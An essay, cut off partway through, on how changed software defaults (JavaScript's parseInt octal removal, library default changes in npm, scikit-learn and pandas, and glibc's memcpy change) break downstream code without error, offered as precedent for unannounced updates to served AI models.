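# Changed software defaults as a precedent for unannounced changes in AI model behaviour

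## Defaults, behavioural changes and two meanings of "silent"

When the makers of a program change one of its defaults, code that relied on the old default can keep running but return different results. The JavaScript call `parseInt("010")`, which turns a piece of text into a whole number, returned 8 in many older browsers and returns 10 in current ones. A web page containing that call could start showing a different number without an error message, even though nobody had edited the page. Applications that use AI models face a similar problem. The company that runs a model can update it, or change the instructions and settings around it, while the application keeps sending the same requests. Programmers have dealt with changed defaults for decades and have left a fairly good written record of what went wrong and what helped.

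A *default* is the value or behaviour a system uses when the user specifies none. The call above didn't specify a number base, as `parseInt("010", 10)` does, so the browser supplied one. An *interface* is the part of a program that other programs use, consisting of the names they can call, the values they can pass in and the kind of answer they get back. A *version* is one identified state of a program, usually with a number. Under the common convention of semantic versioning, a move from 3.2.1 to 4.0.0 signals incompatible changes, while a move to 3.3.0 or 3.2.2 signals only compatible additions or fixes.

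A *downstream application* is software that depends on a model, library (code packaged for other programs to reuse) or platform run by someone else. A *breaking change* makes existing downstream applications fail or give wrong results. For example, an update that makes an online shop charge customers the wrong amount is a breaking change, even if the shop never crashes.

### Changes that raise an error and changes that don't

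Whether anyone notices a breaking change depends a good deal on whether the interface itself changed. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, reviewed 97 studies covering code libraries, web services and Linux distributions. They call a change *syntactic* when it alters the structure of the interface, such as by removing a function or changing the type of value it accepts. Code written for the old interface then usually produces an error. In Java, the compiler, which translates source code for the machine, often catches the error before anyone runs the application. In Python or JavaScript, the error may not appear until the program reaches the affected line.

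A *behavioural change* alters what a system does while the way of calling it stays the same. In version 1.6, Django, a Python framework for building websites, changed the default of its true-or-false field from `False` to `None`. If the programmer had set no default, the field now started out with no value instead of as false. Every name in the old code still existed, so Python reported no error. As Chen and colleagues point out, changes like this are noticed only when later code depends on the affected value, or when a project runs the same tests against both versions, and most projects have no such tests.

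A behavioural change can still cause an error, though. Of the 296 behavioural incompatibilities in Java libraries that Chen and colleagues cite, 162 changed the value a function returned, 29 changed stored data or side effects, and 105 changed which errors a function raises. For example, a function that used to return an empty result for a missing entry and now raises an error has changed only its behaviour, but it may well stop the program immediately.

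Behavioural changes are also common. In one collection of 1,519 breaking changes from npm, the main repository of JavaScript packages, 1,034 (68%) were behavioural. Researchers have nevertheless studied syntactic changes more. Of the 21 studies in the review that deal with the nature of breaking changes, 18 examine syntactic changes and 9 examine behavioural ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to behavioural changes being harder to measure. A tool can list syntactic changes by comparing the code of two versions, but finding a behavioural change requires a test that happens to trigger it or a person who reads the code.

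### Unannounced and unsignalled

Programmers often call a change "silent", which can mean either that the maker told nobody about it or that nothing visible happens when the affected code runs. The two meanings are easy to confuse.

The standard for the C programming language shows that a change can be silent in one sense but not the other. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, accompanied its C standard with a Rationale, a document explaining the committee's decisions. One of the committee's aims was to avoid "quiet changes", which cause a program "to work differently without notice". The Rationale marked the important cases in its text with the words QUIET CHANGE, so anyone who read it knew about them, even though the compiler gave no warning.

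*Quiet Changes, Part II* (Plauger, 1990), the second of two columns on the subject by the committee's secretary, took programmers through these cases one by one. One concerned the `switch` statement, which chooses what to do next by comparing a number with a list of values. On a machine with 16-bit integers, some older compilers cut a longer number down to its last 16 bits before comparing, so 131,073 became 1 and matched the entry for 1. Under the standard, the compiler compares the whole number and finds no match, so the same source code is still valid but behaves differently.

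A "silent" change can be unannounced or unsignalled, or both. A change is *unannounced* if the provider did not tell users about it by the time it took effect. It is *unsignalled* if affected software runs without an error or warning, whether or not anyone announced the change. (A compiler warning also counts as a signal.) Suppose a delivery company's service returns the price of sending a parcel. The call `price(5)` has always meant five pounds in weight, and the company now changes the default unit to kilograms.

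| | Signalled | Unsignalled |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | The release notes describe the change, and any call that leaves out the unit stops with an error. | The release notes describe the change. Old calls still work and return higher prices. |
| **Unannounced** | The company publishes nothing, and one morning calls that leave out the unit start to fail with an error. | The company publishes nothing. Old calls still work and return higher prices. |

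The C committee's quiet changes belong in the top right cell, and so does JavaScript's octal change, which the language standard announced. Users there depend entirely on reading the notes and working out which of their own calls are affected. A change to Microsoft's Azure cloud service falls close to the bottom left. According to Chen and colleagues, its networking service began returning a new property called `ipTags` before the specification mentioned it, and client programs that couldn't parse an unknown field broke. The operators of those programs at least had a failure to investigate, whereas in the bottom right cell a customer may be the first to notice the change.

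Software makers can often move a change from the right-hand column to the left. Plauger thought a good compiler could warn about nearly all the quiet changes. The exception was a change to requests for zero bytes of memory, which needed a check while the program ran. Plauger had not yet heard of a compiler that offered such warnings, and added that programmers would want them only while upgrading old code. People soon ignore a warning that appears on every run.

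### The principle of least astonishment

A default can surprise users even if it never changes. The usual rule of thumb, the *principle of least astonishment* (or least surprise), is that a system should behave the way most of its users expect. The principle grew out of discussions of PL/I, a programming language that a committee from IBM and its user group SHARE first designed in 1963. PL/I used defaults almost everywhere. Abrahams (1978) explains in *The PL/I Programming Language* that the designers included them largely so that people could write programs without learning about obscure features they didn't need. By 1967 PL/I programmers were referring to a "Law of Least Astonishment", which their language was well known for violating.

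The favourite example was the sum 25 + 1/3. PL/I either stopped with an error or, if the programmer had switched off the relevant check, gave 5.33333333333333. The reason lies in how the language decides the number of digits in a result when the programmer doesn't specify it. Each ordinary decimal number has a precision (p, q), meaning p digits in all, of which q come after the decimal point. So 25 has precision (2, 0), and 1 and 3 each have (1, 0). No result may exceed some maximum number of digits N, which depends on the system. With N = 15, the rules that Abrahams sets out work through the sum like this:

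1. Dividing a number of precision (p, q) by one of precision (r, s) gives a result with N digits, of which N − p + q − s come after the point. For 1/3 that is 15 digits with 15 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 14 after the point, or 0.33333333333333.
2. Addition keeps the larger number of decimal places, here 14. The total number of digits is the smaller of N and max(p − q, r − s) + max(q, s) + 1. For 25 plus the result of the division, that is the smaller of 15 and 2 + 14 + 1 = 17, so 15.
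3. Fifteen digits with 14 after the point leave room for one digit before it. The true answer, 25.33333333333333, needs two. The 2 is lost and 5.33333333333333 remains.

The designers had written the rules to preserve digits on the right except in division, where some loss is unavoidable. When the addition ran out of space, it therefore dropped digits on the left, where the loss does the most damage. Writing 01/3 instead of 1/3 fixes the problem because the extra zero makes the dividend two digits long. The division then keeps only 13 decimal places, and the sum comes out as 25.3333333333333.

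Defenders of PL/I replied that this is what happens when fixed-point arithmetic, which works with a set number of decimal places, reaches the limit of its capacity. They had a point, since the result followed from published rules and the language signalled the fault when the check was switched on. But hardly anyone who writes 25 + 1/3 thinks about digit capacity, and under the principle, a default should match what users expect, however well the manual explains it.

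The principle is hard to apply because users differ. OdeToCode (2007), a programming blog, describes it as more of a policy than a rule, since designers have to pick which class of user they want to avoid surprising. The best guide is often what those users already know. Under The Art of Unix Programming's *Rule of Least Surprise*, a designer should model a new interface on those of similar programs, and the + on a calculator should always mean addition. The developers of Subversion, a tool for tracking versions of files, applied the idea by copying the behaviour of an older tool, CVS, as closely as they could. The operating-system project FreeBSD also applies it to changes in its own system. As the system evolves, visible changes should surprise users as little as possible, and FreeBSD gives arbitrarily rearranging the variables in its file of start-up defaults as an example of a violation.

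A bad default that stays in place long enough therefore creates expectations of its own. Newcomers to JavaScript were astonished that `parseInt("010")` gave 8, but code that used the call to read base-8 numbers would go wrong if it returned 10. The principle is then a reason both to change the default and to keep it.

The C committee had to settle a dispute of this sort. Compilers disagreed about what should happen when a program subtracts, for example, 48 from a small number stored in a type that can't hold negative values. Under the "unsigned preserving" rule from Bell Labs, the result also had to be non-negative, so a subtraction that should have gone below zero produced a huge positive number. Under the rival "value preserving" rule, the result was an ordinary negative number. According to Plauger, the best argument for value preserving was that its results were surprising less often,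 and the best argument against it was that programmers had written UNIX and a lot of other important code under the Bell Labs rule. Either choice would quietly change the behaviour of programs written for the other. Value preserving won after a heated debate, partly because several groups had already got UNIX running with a compiler that used it. Plauger, who had been on the winning side, later called the affair "a tempest in a teapot".

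Hyrum's law, which Titus Winters named after Hyrum Wright, takes the point about expectations further. Wright, a software engineer at Google, spent years changing code that much of the company's other software relied on, and found that even the simplest change could cause a failure in a distant system. He concluded that once an interface has enough users, every behaviour they can observe will have somebody relying on it, whatever the interface's makers promised. Speed is a typical case. Even if the makers guarantee nothing about response times, users build their software around the speed they are used to, and a slower release then breaks it. Extensive automated testing can reveal these dependencies but can't remove them.

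The law is an engineer's generalisation from very large systems. It applies more strongly as the number of users grows, because among millions of users even very unlikely habits turn up. Plauger thought it fairly unlikely that any existing program relied on the old `switch` behaviour, and he may well have been right about a rare construction in 1990.

### The parts of a served AI model

With an AI language model, nearly everything about the output is observable behaviour of the kind Hyrum's law covers, including the wording, the length and the layout of an answer. Most downstream applications use a *served* model, one that runs on the provider's computers and answers requests over the internet. Several things determine the answer, and each can change separately:

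- **Weights** are the numbers, learned in training, from which the model calculates its output.
- **The snapshot or alias** is the name by which an application requests a model: a snapshot is a version with its own identifier, often dated, that the provider presents as fixed, while an alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot over time.
- **The system prompt** is the set of instructions that the operator of a product gives the model before the user's message.
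- **Default settings** fill in whatever the request leaves out, such as the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers.
- **The router**, in products that have one, decides which model answers a given request.
- **Serving software** runs the weights on the provider's hardware and turns the results into text, so a fault there can spoil the answers of a model whose weights nobody has touched.

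A change to any of these can leave the application's request valid, and the response is still text. Such a change is unsignalled unless the provider builds in a warning, and the provider chooses whether to announce it. What does the record of changed defaults imply for announcing and testing model updates?

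## The JavaScript octal change, 1999 to 2013

Web pages often receive numbers as text, such as a quantity typed into a form or a date sent by a server. JavaScript programmers convert that text with `parseInt`. When a call didn't specify the number base (the *radix*), most browsers used to read text with a leading zero as base 8, or *octal*. The JavaScript standard began discouraging this behaviour in 1999, and the last of the major browsers dropped it in 2013.

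### How parseInt guessed the base

Octal numbers use only the digits 0 to 7, and each place is worth eight times the place to its right, so "10" in octal means 8. C and several other programming languages mark an octal number with a leading zero, and JavaScript followed them. The procedure appears in Ecma International's *ECMA 262 1st edition* (1997), the first standard for the language. (Ecma International is a standards body in Geneva, and its official name for JavaScript is ECMAScript.) Without a base, `parseInt` worked like this:

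1. Skip any spaces at the front and note a plus or minus sign.
2. If the rest starts with 0x or 0X, use base 16. If it starts with any other 0, use base 8. Otherwise use base 10.
3. Read digits from the left, stop at the first character that isn't a digit in that base, and ignore everything after it.
4. Return the value of the digits read, or "not a number" if there were none.

Stopping at the first invalid digit did as much harm as reading a leading 0 as a sign of octal. The 8 in "08" isn't an octal digit, so `parseInt` read the 0, stopped and returned 0. A note in the standard warned that programmers would get no indication when this happened.

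| Text | Result in base 8 | Result in base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| "07" | 7 | 7 |
| "08" | 0 | 8 |
| "010" | 8 | 10 |
| "0321" | 209 | 321 |
| "0755" | 493 | 755 |

In the last row, the octal value is 7 × 64 + 5 × 8 + 5 = 493. The fault was so hard to pin down because "01" to "07", in the first row, have the same value in either base.

One of the earliest complaints was van der Walt's 2000 report to Mozilla, *parseInt ERROR with leading zeros (08 and 09 give incorrect values)*. Mozilla ran the project behind the Netscape browser and later Firefox. The report included a three-line test page that converted "07", "08" and "09". Only the last two came out wrong, in two versions of Netscape and in Internet Explorer 5. Mozilla closed the report as invalid because parseInt was doing what the manuals said, and advised giving the base explicitly. Mozilla marked at least eight later reports as duplicates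 of this one.

People usually ran into the problem with dates and times, because these often contain zero-padded numbers. In 2013, csantos.pti, in *javascript date no working for 8 november 2012 and 9 november 2012*, described a page that split text like "20121108" into year, month and day and called `parseInt` on each part. Firefox 20 got 7 and 10 November right but turned both 8 and 9 November into 31 October, because the day had become 0 and JavaScript treats day 0 of a month as the last day of the previous month. The same code would also have failed throughout August and September, when the month is "08" or "09", giving 81 wrong dates a year. A programmer who tested it with the current date between 10 October and 7 November would have seen nothing wrong.

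Other people also reported the fault in 2008. Launchpad's *javascript* (2008), an entry in the bug tracker for Ubuntu Linux, involved days that a server program printed with two digits. A report to Mozilla that year described a counter that reset every time it reached 000008.

These errors were easier to notice, because a zero where there should be an 8 looks odd. Longer numbers gave answers that looked reasonable. In 2008 jnsears, in *Leading zero causes incorrect results from javascript:parseInt()*, noticed that "0321" came out as 209. Yet in 2004 pwbryan, in *parseInt returns 0 for '08' and '09'*, had told Mozilla that the function failed on those two values and worked for every other padded number tried, such as 0011 and 00012. In octal those are 9 and 10, so pwbryan had apparently seen two more instances of the fault while looking for it and accepted them as correct.

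### The 2009 debate

The first edition of the standard required browsers to read a number with a leading zero as octal. The third edition, in 1999, let browser makers choose octal or decimal and encouraged them to choose decimal. Ten years later, Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari still used octal, while Opera used decimal.

In February 2009 Allen Wirfs-Brock of Microsoft, who was working on the next edition of the JavaScript standard, noticed that nobody had changed the draft to disallow octal, although notes from an earlier review said the committee had decided to do so. In *parseInt and implicit octal constants*, Wirfs-Brock (2009) asked the committee's mailing list whether this was a later change of mind or an editing oversight, and set out three choices. He called leaving the matter to each browser "the cop-out". He considered requiring octal safe, because it was what most of the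 web already did. Forbidding it, he wrote, was "brave (ie, risky)" but would give a better language in the long run.

Mark Miller of Google thought Opera's survival might show that the web could work without octal, and he would vote to disallow it if Opera's experience had been good. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple preferred to require octal because the gain in usability seemed too small to justify any risk to existing pages. He also doubted that Opera proved much, because some of its peculiarities would have been unacceptable in Firefox or Safari. Douglas Crockford, the author of a popular book on JavaScript, agreed. He would have accepted the breakage if programmers had had no way to state the base, but they did have one. "The smart kids are using the radix parameter," he wrote, and the others might already have written code that depended on the bad behaviour.

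Hallvord Steen of Opera then searched the company's records and found six reports about octal and `parseInt` from 2002 to 2009. Half concerned test suites or documentation pages, and the rest seemed to come from programmers experimenting. As far as Steen could tell, Opera had never received a report about a production website that used `parseInt` for octal.

The only evidence anyone brought to the discussion was that Opera had used decimal parsing on the live web for seven years with no known breakage. This was better than nothing, but it relied on complaints, and a visitor to a page that shows 755 instead of 493 may not realize anything is wrong. Opera also had far fewer users than Internet Explorer, and site owners were less likely to test in it.

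Wirfs-Brock argued that the decision should depend on whether disallowing octal would fix more bugs than it created. The change would fix unnoticed bugs in pages where programmers had called `parseInt` on user input without thinking about leading zeros, but it would create new bugs in pages that deliberately used `parseInt` to read octal numbers. Wirfs-Brock expected it to fix more than it created, but thought this would be hard to prove because most of the hidden bugs would appear only with particular input.

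The test shows that Crockford's argument is incomplete. Many programmers who left out the base had never heard of octal, as the bug reports show, and a change to decimal would fix their code without any work on their part. Crockford's caution protects only programmers who wanted octal but didn't specify base 8, and nobody in the discussion could identify one.

James Graham worried instead that if the standard required decimal and the browsers carried on with octal, programmers would be no better able to predict what a browser would do, and the standard would be pointless. He therefore wanted to write down what Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple already did. Herman Venter, who had worked on Microsoft's JScript .NET, recalled that supporting octal there had been far easier than updating all the test cases that failed without it.

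Two other proposals would have avoided changing the meaning of old calls. Wirfs-Brock suggested adding a new function, `parseInteger`, with the corrected behaviour and moving `parseInt` to an appendix for legacy features. David-Sarah Hopwood liked the idea, partly because a new function could also report invalid characters instead of just stopping at them. Graham objected that two functions with the same purpose and slightly different rules would make the language harder to learn. Garrett Smith pointed out that a page calling `parseInteger` would fail in any browser that didn't have it yet, whereas `parseInt(x, 10)` already worked nearly everywhere.

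Breton Slivka proposed that `parseInt` raise an error either whenever the base was missing or, to break fewer programs, only when it was missing and the text began with a zero. That would turn "a silent bug into a noisy bug". In the terms used earlier, it would have made the change signalled. It would also have stopped pages that were working correctly, including every page that converted "07" and got 7. The committee adopted neither version.

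Ecma's members approved the fifth edition, which forbade octal, on 3 December 2009. The change appears in Annex E, a list of incompatibilities with the third edition. The annex has 27 entries as reproduced in javascript.ru's *Annotated ECMAScript 5.1*, and the one on `parseInt` is a single sentence stating that browsers may no longer treat text beginning with a 0 as octal. A programmer who read it would have known about the change three years before most browsers made it. The press release from Ecma International (2009) described how Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla, Opera and Yahoo had tested trial versions over the summer to make sure that the new edition remained compatible with existing web applications. It didn't mention `parseInt`, so a programmer who read only the press release would have had no reason to look for the change.

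### How the browsers changed

The new standard could affect web pages only once browsers followed it. Mozilla tried first, in 2010, after linuxed7 reported yet again, in *parseInt() uses radix 8 if the string starts with '0'*, that "08" gave 0. One participant quoted Annex E and wondered whether any websites used octal without specifying the base ("Precious few naturally, but still..."). Brendan Eich, the creator of JavaScript, opposed changing how ordinary code behaved. "Don't break the web," Eich wrote, adding that Mozilla shouldn't waste time on something likely to lose it market share.

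Mozilla's engineers settled on a compromise built around *strict mode*, a tidier version of the language that was new in the fifth edition. Programmers switch it on by writing "use strict" in their code. Calling `parseInt("08")` returned 8 in strict code and 0 in ordinary code, so old pages would keep their old results.

Mozilla only briefly let the caller's strictness determine which base `parseInt` used. A Mozilla engineer, jimb, argued in *parseInt should not use caller's strictness in choosing radix* that a function shouldn't behave differently depending on who calls it. His example was `["0377"].map(parseInt)`, in which the built-in function `map` applies `parseInt` to every item in a list and passes it a base of 0, which counts as no base. The caller that mattered would be the page's own code if Mozilla had written `map` in C++, but `map` itself if Mozilla had written it in JavaScript.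 The line could therefore return 255 or 377 depending on a detail of the browser that web programmers couldn't see. A practical consideration was that Safari's developers were planning to ignore the new rule. Mozilla went back to octal everywhere and acknowledged in a source code comment that this violated the standard.

Some of Mozilla's engineers thought the change would never happen. rspeyer's report, *parseInt should interpret numbers with leading 0s as decimal, not octal*, was about Rhino, Mozilla's other JavaScript engine. In the discussion that followed, one engineer wanted to remove the octal guess but didn't believe the web could support the change.

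Microsoft was next, with a 2010 test version of Internet Explorer 9 that parsed "0755" as 755, but only in standards mode. Pages displayed in one of the browser's older compatibility modes kept octal. This was also a compromise, but it applied to a whole page at once, so it avoided the trouble with `map`. Walden, the Mozilla engineer who had written the strict-mode version, admitted in a February 2011 blog post to having thought no browser maker would dare to make the change. "Surprisingly browsers aren't all playing chicken here," Walden wrote, and hoped that Microsoft's experience would help the others decide.

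In V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, the change added five lines of code and removed five. Yang (2011) submitted it in August 2011 as *Fixing issue 1645, removing detection of octal numbers through 0-prefix*, but worried that it might "break the Internet". The first reviewer had no data on whether it would, and suggested building a special copy of the browser and trying some websites by hand. The second noted that Firefox 6 still used octal and advised great caution, and Chrome kept octal for another year.

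WebKit, the engine behind Safari, made the change in one evening. On 2 January 2012 Barraclough (2012), in *ES5 prohibits parseInt from supporting octal*, filed a report that cited only the relevant section of the standard and Annex E. Barraclough attached a patch eight minutes later, and it was in the code about two hours after that. The patch broke two of WebKit's own tests, which still expected octal, and Barraclough fixed them before midnight. In March, Han (2012), in *[JSC] Testcase ecma/TypeConversion/9.3.1-3.js failed*, found another failing test, an old one that expected "0022" to give 18 when it now gave 22. The new behaviour reached the public in Safari 6.

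WebKit's change put pressure on Chrome, which at the time combined WebKit with V8. The two projects shared tests, so a test that now required decimal parsing started failing in Chrome. Lam (2012), in *[chromium, v8] ES5 prohibits parseInt from supporting octal*, records that the test passed in August 2012 with a new version of V8, failed again the next day after the team withdrew that version, and was passing for good by September. Users got the new rule in Chrome 23 later that year.

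That left Firefox, where Walden, under the name Waldo, reopened the question in 2012 in *Make parseInt("042") === 42, now that other engines are moving that way*, arguing that decimal might be more compatible with the web than Mozilla had supposed. Early in 2013 someone pointed to a programmer whose code converted a timestamp correctly in Chrome but wrongly in Firefox, and said this was becoming a compatibility problem "in the opposite direction". Walden replied, "I say we just do this." Firefox 21 made the change that spring, and Mozilla recorded it in the `parseInt` manual page, the developer release notes and a list of changes that might affect websites.

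Compatibility was a reason to keep octal in 2009 but a reason to drop it by 2013. In 2009, three of the four browsers used octal, and programmers had tested their pages in them. By 2013, programmers were testing in Chrome, seeing "08" become 8 and assuming that this was how JavaScript worked. Their pages then failed in Firefox, the only big browser that had not changed. This happened with the faulty dates of November 2012, which Chrome and Internet Explorer got right. Firefox's old default was now causing bugs in code written after the rule changed, and those bugs also came without an error message.

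The safest choice for each browser maker was to do what the others were doing. Mozilla cited Safari in 2010, Google cited Firefox in 2011, and Mozilla cited all the other browsers in 2012. The difference by then was that Microsoft had gone first and no disaster had followed. Nothing in this record suggests that anyone had learned much in the meantime about how many pages used octal.

### The explicit base

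The advice to specify the number base explicitly was right throughout. `parseInt("08", 10)` gives 8 under the rules of 1997, 1999 and 2009, in all of these browsers, before and after each of them changed. Mozilla gave van der Walt this advice in 2000 and was still giving it in 2013. A programmer who wants octal can write `parseInt("0755", 8)` and get 493 just as reliably.

It is difficult to get programmers to specify the base. When a programmer called Portman asked about "08" on Stack Overflow in 2009, the most popular reply was to add the base. Portman had already found that solution and hated it as "pedantic, confusing, and verbose", since it meant an extra argument in every call. Others suggested replacing `parseInt` with a private version that assumed base 10, but a reader later pointed out that one of these could no longer parse hexadecimal numbers like "0xFFFFFF". In the Rhino discussion,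 somebody offered a replacement that restored octal after the change. It used base 8 for anything with a leading zero, even when the programmer had specified base 10, so it would have broken the only calls that had always been safe.

Automatic code checkers worked better than advice. JSLint, Crockford's program for finding bad habits in JavaScript, routinely warned about any `parseInt` call without a base. *Attention passengers* (Lippert, 2003) explains that a number written directly in the code with a leading zero is visible before the program runs, so Lippert made Microsoft's JScript .NET compiler warn about it. A compiler usually can't check the text that reaches `parseInt` in this way, because a user hasn't typed it yet. But the missing base is visible in the code, so a checker can flag every risky call even though nobody can tell in advance which ones will receive an "08". It will also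 flag many calls that never do, and it doesn't help with old pages that nobody maintains.

Python's default might have been a better choice for JavaScript from the start. Python's equivalent function uses base 10 by default and infers the base only if the programmer gives it as 0. Even then, it raises an error for "08" instead of returning 0.

### How much code broke

People sometimes describe the octal change as a trap set for working programs. Two readers criticized it on Portman's page, without naming a program that had broken. One wrote in 2018 that the fifth edition had "decided to break other code", and the other predicted in 2020 that the change would cause "some really nasty bugs".

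The change caused few known problems. WebKit's old tests failed because they checked for octal. Mozilla had to correct some of its own tests and one line of code that used `parseInt("0755")` to write an octal number. Somebody warned that the change would break processing.js, a graphics library that used `parseInt` on Java-style numbers, but added that the library would be trivial to fix. In *Changed Behavior in "Parsing Numbers from String*, Zey was following a video lesson on the danger of leaving out the base, in which the instructor showed `parseInt("012")` returning 10. Zey got 12 in Chrome 30.

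Surprises from the old default are far easier to find than surprises from the new one, and they continued wherever old software was still in use. In 2015 Erstad, in *parseInt Returning Zero for parseInt('09') and parseInt('08')*, described encountering the fault in the database MongoDB, which had its own JavaScript engine. That same year, a reader of Portman's page described spending three days on an error that turned eight o'clock into midnight, but only in Internet Explorer 7 or a newer version's compatibility mode. Critics would say the change was announced but unsignalled, yet most of the people visibly affected were still using software that lacked it.

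The evidence is seriously biased, though, because people were more likely to report problems with the old default than breakage caused by the change. A programmer who expected 8 and got 0 would notice and write to somebody. A page that had correctly read "0755" as 493 for ten years and then began to return 755 might belong to a company whose programmer had left long before. Anyone who found the cause would probably have fixed the page without telling a browser maker.

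A related change a year later suggests that people are more likely to report a problem when it causes an error. In 2014 Mozilla tried to follow a draft of the next standard by rejecting numbers like 08 when they appeared directly in the code. Affected pages stopped with an error, and reports of broken websites soon appeared in *Early error on '0' followed by '8' or '9' in numeric literals* (Zbarsky, 2014). Some sites had written dates as `new Date(2013,08,12)`, and some servers were sending account numbers with leading zeros. Mozilla decided to withdraw the change. Numbers like these may have been more common than octal text in `parseInt`, so the comparison doesn't prove that the earlier change did hidden damage, but it does make the silence after Firefox 21 weaker evidence that the change was harmless.

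Nobody seems to have carried out the test that Wirfs-Brock proposed. It would have required collecting a large sample of pages, finding the calls to `parseInt` that had no base and received text with a leading zero, and working out which answer each page's author had wanted. The browser makers' trials in 2009 might have provided some of this data, but Ecma's press release gave no figures, so it is unclear how many pages the change repaired or how many it broke.

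## How changed defaults break programs, and how software projects limit the damage

Since the `parseInt` change, researchers have counted changed defaults in other software. They have fairly good figures for how often defaults change and how much code relies on them, but much weaker figures for how many programs went wrong as a result.

### How often defaults change

The npm sample in which 68% of breaking changes were behavioural comes from Kong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem*. They picked 381 popular projects at random and searched for changes that the developers had documented as breaking. After dropping changes with no stated reason, they had 1,519 from 131 projects. In 203 of these, about a fifth of the behavioural changes, the developers had changed the default, or what happened when the user gave no value. In npm's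 own command-line tool, for example, leaving out the depth of a printed list began to mean a depth of zero.

The 68% covers only breaking changes that developers knew about and documented. To look for others, Kong and colleagues ran each project's tests before and after 16,371 randomly chosen code changes. Tests that had passed began to fail in 173 cases. Developers had documented 165 of these, but a breaking change is hard to miss when it makes a project's own tests fail. When Kong and colleagues ran the tests on 2,724 documented breaking changes, the tests missed 19%, and nobody knows how many other changes both the tests and the developers missed.

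In *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries*, Montandon, Silva and colleagues (2024) looked only at changed defaults, in three Python libraries: scikit-learn for machine learning, NumPy for numerical calculation and pandas for tables of data. They found 93 changed defaults recorded in the libraries' documentation, then searched a large collection of public notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) for calls that relied on one of them.

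| Library | Changed defaults | Notebooks using the library | Notebooks relying on a changed default |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 77 | 194,099 | 67,747 (35%) |
| pandas | 11 | 348,899 | 73,469 (21%) |
| NumPy | 5 | 584,995 | 738 (0.13%) |

Montandon and colleagues counted a notebook as affected if it called a scikit-learn function without setting the argument whose default had changed. They write that 35% of the library's client programs "are affected", and *Who Broke Me?* (2026) repeats the claim. Nobody ran the notebooks under both versions to see whether the results differed.

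Some of the exposed calls can't have given different results when the defaults changed. In scikit-learn, 45,844 of the 317,648 exposed calls are to two functions for building random forests, a common kind of statistical model. Their default changed only in name, and the new name gives the same value as the old one. In pandas, 51,631 of the 172,152 exposed calls rely on a default that turns on a store of already converted dates, which affects speed.

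The NumPy figure, however, is probably too low. Three of NumPy's five changed defaults concern a security setting called `allow_pickle`, but the count includes only five calls that rely on it, all to the function `read_array`. It includes none to `load`, NumPy's ordinary function for opening a data file, which changed in the same release and is far more common.

### A better default with different results

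The best-known example from the study is a setting called `gamma` in scikit-learn's `SVC`, a program that learns to sort items into categories. By default, `SVC` rates the similarity of two items as exp(−gamma × d²), where d is the distance between them. Similarity is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as d grows, and a larger gamma makes it fall faster.

Before version 0.22, the default was `auto`, which sets gamma to 1/n, where n is the number of measurements for each item. The new default, `scale`, sets gamma to 1/(n × v), where v is the variance of all the values in the data. When Montandon and colleagues ran the same script under versions 0.21 and 0.22 on 18,000 newsgroup posts about 20 topics, accuracy rose from 0.05 with the old version to 0.82 with the new one.

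The formulas show why the difference was so large. In this collection, each post is a list of about 130,000 numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, scaled so that their squares add up to 1.

1. Under `auto`, gamma is 1/130,000, or about 0.0000077. Two posts with no words in common have d² = 2, so their similarity is exp(−0.000015), or 0.99998. To `SVC`, every post looks almost identical to every other. An accuracy of 0.05 is what guessing among 20 topics would give.
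2. The squares of the 130,000 values add up to 1 and the average value is close to zero, so the variance is about 1/130,000. Under `scale`, gamma is therefore about 1.
3. The similarity of the same two posts is now exp(−2), or 0.14, and `SVC` can tell them apart.

The new default is plainly better here, but it can still cause trouble. Suppose a company had noticed that its classifier was poor and was sending nearly every post to a human moderator. After the update, the classifier would give high-confidence predictions for far more posts, and the company would need to check whether its rules for bypassing the moderator still made sense. A researcher rerunning an old notebook would get a number that didn't match the published one. The size of the effect depends on the data, and if the data already has a variance of 1, the two formulas agree and nothing changes.

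### Why version numbers often fail to warn

Semantic versioning is supposed to show users when to expect a change like this, but it often doesn't. Chen and colleagues cite work by Raemaekers and colleagues on Maven, the main repository of Java libraries, in which 35.7% of minor releases and 23.8% of patch releases contained at least one breaking change. Ochoa and colleagues found that the share of non-major Maven releases with breaking changes fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. They also found that breaking changes affected only 7.9% of client programs, because most of the changes were to functions that few programs used. Even so, users can't safely rely on the version number alone to judge whether a release is compatible.

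One reason is that projects use version numbers differently. Scikit-learn's convention makes 0.22 a major release, and it contained 43 of the library's 77 changed defaults. NumPy allows breaking changes in minor releases after at least two earlier releases have carried a warning. The pandas developers say they save breaking changes for major releases, but they make an exception for bug fixes and say that telling a bug fix from a breaking change is "a judgement call". They changed six defaults in minor releases between versions 1.1 and 1.5.

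Maintainers also don't know what other people's code relies on. According to Chen and colleagues, popular Java functions break about as often as obscure ones, perhaps because the maintainers can't tell which are popular. A maintainer who thinks of a change as a bug fix or a speed improvement will choose a version number to match.

Users can also receive a change from a library they have never heard of, because libraries use other libraries. In one npm study that Chen and colleagues cite, 57.8% of the breaking changes that caused trouble came from packages that the affected project hadn't chosen directly. The project's developers could have checked the version of every library on their own list without finding the cause.

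### The memcpy change and Adobe Flash

A change to `memcpy` in 2010 shows how much trouble an apparently harmless improvement can cause. On 29 September, JCHuynh (2010), in *Strange sound on mp3 flash website*, reported distorted sound in Fedora 14, a forthcoming version of a Linux-based operating system. The sound came from Adobe Flash, the browser plugin that then played much of the web's audio and video. The cause was an update to glibc, the library of basic functions that most Linux programs use, rather than any change Adobe had made to Flash.

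`memcpy` copies a block of data from one place in memory to another. In C, the two places must not overlap, and a separate function, `memmove`, handles cases where they do. Flash called `memcpy` on overlapping places anyway, which did no visible harm while glibc copied from the front of the block to the back. The new version of glibc copied from back to front on some processors.

Suppose that five memory cells hold the letters A to E, and a program wants to move the last four letters one cell to the left:

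| Letters copied | Front to back | Back to front |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A B C D E | A B C D E |
| 1 | B B C D E | A B C E E |
| 2 | B C C D E | A B E E E |
| 3 | B C D D E | A E E E E |
| 4 | B C D E E | E E E E E |

Copying front to back gives the right answer, B C D E, in the first four cells. Copying back to front overwrites each letter before the program has moved it. The real function copies many bytes at a time, so the damage is patchier, but it is easy to hear in an audio stream.

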